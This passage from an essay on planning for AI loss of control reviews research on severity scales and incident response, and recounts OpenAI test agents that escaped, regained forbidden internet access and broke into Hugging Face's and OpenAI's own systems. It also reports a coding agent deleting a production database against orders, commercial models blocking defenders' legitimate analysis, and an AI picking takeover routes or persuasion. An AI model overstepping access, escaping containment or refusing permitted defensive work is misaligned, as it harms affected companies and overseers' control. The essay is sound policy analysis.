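Planners also need to know which failures to plan for, but official definitions of lost control differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare two in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people have lost control if they can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first *International AI Safety Report* used a stricter definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent recently wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. That counts as loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's,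 because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate each scenario by its severity, which is how many people it harms and how badly, and by its persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. Stopping the AI may not be enough, since switching off an AI that has helped to release a virus doesn't end the epidemic. They compare interrupting the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes, which leaves the fallen ones down. Even a scenario with low persistence may therefore leave a lot of damage to repair.

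The scale has three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which the researchers took from an American government threshold for a national-level cyberattack and adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

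Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. That proportion doesn't show how often a loss of control would be survivable, because the 12 are only the scenarios that writers described in enough detail to price, and Stix and colleagues note that extinction is unusually easy to price.

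A more basic weakness of the method is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the 12 scenarios all lie along one line. The chart can't distinguish a ruinous blackout that ends in a day from a less costly failure that nobody can stop, although responders would treat the two very differently. The researchers also left out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome was too uncertain for their method.

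Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the newer definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. People need a recovery plan for the extremely costly cases, but no plan will help after control is lost in the impossible ones, so they have to act beforehand to make recovery possible. His "impossible" category is wider than Stix and colleagues' extinction scenarios because it also includes futures in which people survive but never regain control.

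This is a useful way to allocate effort before an incident. During one, responders may not know which kind they face, and they would lose little by assuming that recovery is possible.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher then divides the recoverable cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines the people in charge. In an accidental one, nothing is working against them, but events move too fast for them to keep control. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so fast that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. Gradually becoming dependent on AI also counts as accidental.

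For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically at a preset limit and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. Breaking the connection between the systems is often enough to stop an accident. Adversaries would adapt, so against them he recommends escalation, in which officials impose increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

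He also sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt.

| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely and isolate particular systems | Use automatic off switches and checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Cut networks and deny computing power | Order emergency shutdowns and split up national networks |
| 2 | Shut down power and industrial production | Shut systems down in several countries at once |

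Class 2 measures against an adversary could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would use them only when humanity is about to lose power altogether, and would mostly not let automatic systems trigger them, because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

If officials restore the networks while copies of an adversarial AI survive, they will face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containment and the return to normal. This step could take a long time, and the network shutdown would keep doing damage in the meantime.

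The scheme responds most slowly in the cases where speed may matter most. If each escalation step takes 12 hours to authorise, the third begins after 36 hours, too late for the 30-hour deadline in the worked example. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this by suggesting circuit breakers with extreme thresholds for cases where an AI has damaged people's ability to respond. He also acknowledges that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. But his framework leaves out detection, and it doesn't explain how responders would tell an adversary from an accident in the first hours. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, a breaker that resets quickly could let the adversary resume.

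### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The companies' accounts give at least an outline of a real race of this kind.

| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that an agent has had forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team removes the agents' access and rebuilds the affected service, but they regain internet access by 8 July |
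| 11–13 July | The main intrusion into Hugging Face takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system, which it can't yet identify, broke in and that it has responded |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

Most of OpenAI's delay came before anyone understood the problem. About eight weeks passed between the sign in late May and the alert on 19 July, but only a day between the alert and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen. They restored the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and the problem returned within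 days, much as Gruetzemacher warns.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face did better with less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes software that used AI to pick out real signals from routine noise, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. Even so, the intrusion lasted about four days, and the early probes were each too minor to trigger an alarm, according to a summary by one of the post-mortem's co-authors, published by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute. Part of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

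OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems and begun containment before the two companies' teams spoke. But Hugging Face could contain only what happened on its own systems. The agents were still running, and they went on breaking into parts of OpenAI's internal network until 19 July.

To recover, Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials and, according to SANS, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because responders couldn't tell harmless test code from hostile software. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had led the intrusion. It also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

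OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had such monitoring in July but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring is plausible, but the company improved the system with hindsight, so it may do less well on a different kind of incident.

The new rule for responders seems more important. When they get one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

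Most of the evidence about OpenAI's own detection comes from OpenAI. It asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, which ended before the company's alert.

The incident shows that people can stop a group of capable AI agents after they have escaped from a test, and that a company can miss such an escape for weeks. It is poor evidence about how often recovery would succeed. Even if people could contain only 1 in 20 such incidents, the first would have a 5 percent chance of ending well. The agents were also only trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to survive a shutdown or take power might have used the eight weeks very differently.

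The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of AI agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Those records would be a better guide to the odds of recovery than one famous case, although they would still miss undetected incidents. Kulveit's worry about companies keeping warnings to themselves also applies here, since the public first learned of the July intrusion from the company that suffered it.

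### Making a shutdown possible and survivable

Gruetzemacher proposes two forms of resilience, one of which keeps containment possible however capable the AI is. For example, robots could need regular authorisation from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software can't override it. An AI that took over the robots would then control them only until the authorisation ran out. Power stations could have physical off switches that nobody can disable over a network. These ideas build on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's search for safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits.

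The other form of resilience makes a shutdown survivable through measures such as food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and spare power capacity. It also matters before a shutdown, because leaders will hesitate to order one that they expect to kill people.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a shutdown would cost C and would certainly prevent a loss of L if the threat is real. If officials care only about expected cost, they should order it when the probability p that the threat is real satisfies

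p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the loss is an illustrative $1 trillion and a shutdown costs $50 billion, they should wait until the probability reaches 5 percent. If better preparation reduces the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion, they should act at 1 percent. They can then act on weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier, and this could determine whether they regain control.

The policy would probably be hard to follow, because officials who order a shutdown over a 1 percent risk will be wrong in 99 out of 100 such cases. Even if shutdowns do more good than harm on average, few governments would survive a second or third false alarm. Shutdowns that are brief and cause little disruption are easier to defend, which is a good argument for circuit breakers that affect a single data centre.

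Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, especially compared with slowing AI development. That is true of some resilience work, but he also reports that no government has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He isn't sure which organisation could manage the work of listing and closing off the ways recovery could become impossible.

### Where control and resilience pull apart

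Control and resilience often support each other. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the access and permissions its task requires. These limits are a form of control, and they also give responders more time, because an AI with few permissions needs longer to do irreversible harm. The researchers expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so they want emergency plans even if alignment is solved.

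The two aims can also conflict, most obviously over centralisation. An AI is easier to monitor and stop if it runs in a few well-guarded places, but then one failure affects everyone who depends on it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this problem in critical infrastructure. AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications in the United States, while a handful of companies receive most of the investment. The study compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

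AI and the utilities that use it depend on each other, because AI needs power, water, data centres and telecommunications. Shutting down a data centre to stop a rogue agent may cause a blackout if the same data centre runs the software that balances the local grid. The blackout may then stop other data centres that other utilities rely on. Restarting the grid could also be hard if it needs the software, which itself needs power from the grid. Utilities could avoid this by keeping a way to run the grid without AI, but they would have to maintain it through years when nobody used it.

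The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that governments should treat the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, as they do power stations. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group's reasons include the risk that one attack on AI systems could affect several industries.

That would help against outside attackers, but protecting infrastructure usually means keeping it running, whereas containment requires that someone can turn it off. A central off switch is also an attractive target. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers that disconnect the AI if anyone tampers with them. This is the safe choice if the AI is the danger, but if a hospital depends on the AI, an attacker can cut the hospital off from it by tampering with the breaker.

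Safeguards on AI models can also hinder recovery. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The model that helped them recover was therefore one that no developer can recall or switch off. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident, but didn't conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. Developers could also approve trusted defenders in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack.

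Reliance on AI can also take away the skills people would need to work without it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, gives a precedent. Many American states ran their unemployment benefits on software written in COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learned. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the systems going.

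Regaining control from an AI can depend on people who still know how to do its work. Suppose a power company has 200 people who can run its grid without AI, and needs 120 of them to do it. If 10 retire each year and the company trains nobody to replace them, it can still switch the AI off after eight years but not after nine, even if the AI has become no more capable or hostile. This decline can turn a difficult recovery into an impossible one, and it may go unnoticed because the company doesn't need those people in a normal year.

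Price recommends programmes to train people, preserve knowledge and keep up skills in essential occupations, as a reserve in case forecasts about AI prove wrong. These programmes would cost money every year for workers who might never be needed. But a company that can't run without its AI can't credibly threaten to turn it off, so the reserve is part of control as well as insurance.

### Whether recovery matters if the worst case is extinction

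These measures don't help if losing control kills everyone. Gruetzemacher writes that few researchers have studied how to manage a loss of control because they assume it would be unmanageable, and he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for that view. One reason to agree with them is that a superintelligence would presumably anticipate the response and prevent it, so people would have lost before they knew they needed to respond.

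Gruetzemacher argues that whether people can recover control depends partly on how they build the world around the AI. If a route to permanent loss of control depends on robots or laboratory equipment, hardware checks and monitoring might block it. People could start with the easiest routes. An AI that would previously have taken control permanently might then cause an extremely severe disaster from which people could recover.

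How much it helps to close routes to a permanent loss of control depends on whether the AI can choose its route. Suppose there are ten equally likely routes, and engineers close seven. The risk of an accident that follows one of the ten at random falls by 70 percent. But a capable AI that is looking for a route will use one of the remaining three. If any of those is as reliable as the seven that engineers closed, the risk from that AI hasn't fallen.

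Gruetzemacher would therefore close the most reliable routes, so that an AI has to depend on uncertain ones, such as persuading people. If the best remaining route works 30 percent of the time, a single attempt is much less dangerous than before. But an AI that can make three independent attempts has about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once. The improvement lasts only if people notice a failed attempt and stop the AI before it tries again.

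He also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from trying. This might work on some AIs, but it depends on what they want and how they weigh risks, and worst-case control is meant to avoid relying on either. He acknowledges that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might gamble anyway.

Another difficulty with his plan is that keeping recovery possible in every case is itself a form of prevention, applied one step later in the chain of events. People would need an exhaustive list of the ways recovery could become impossible, but advocates of resilience favour recovery partly because nobody can list every threat.

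The objection is therefore right about an AI that can find a route nobody listed and use it before anyone reacts. It is much weaker against accidents and less capable AIs, such as the agents at Hugging Face, and people will probably have to deal with many of those first. Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to strengthen infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. That advice is sound even for someone whose greatest fear is extinction, as long as nobody treats these preparations as a reason to build an AI they couldn't otherwise justify.
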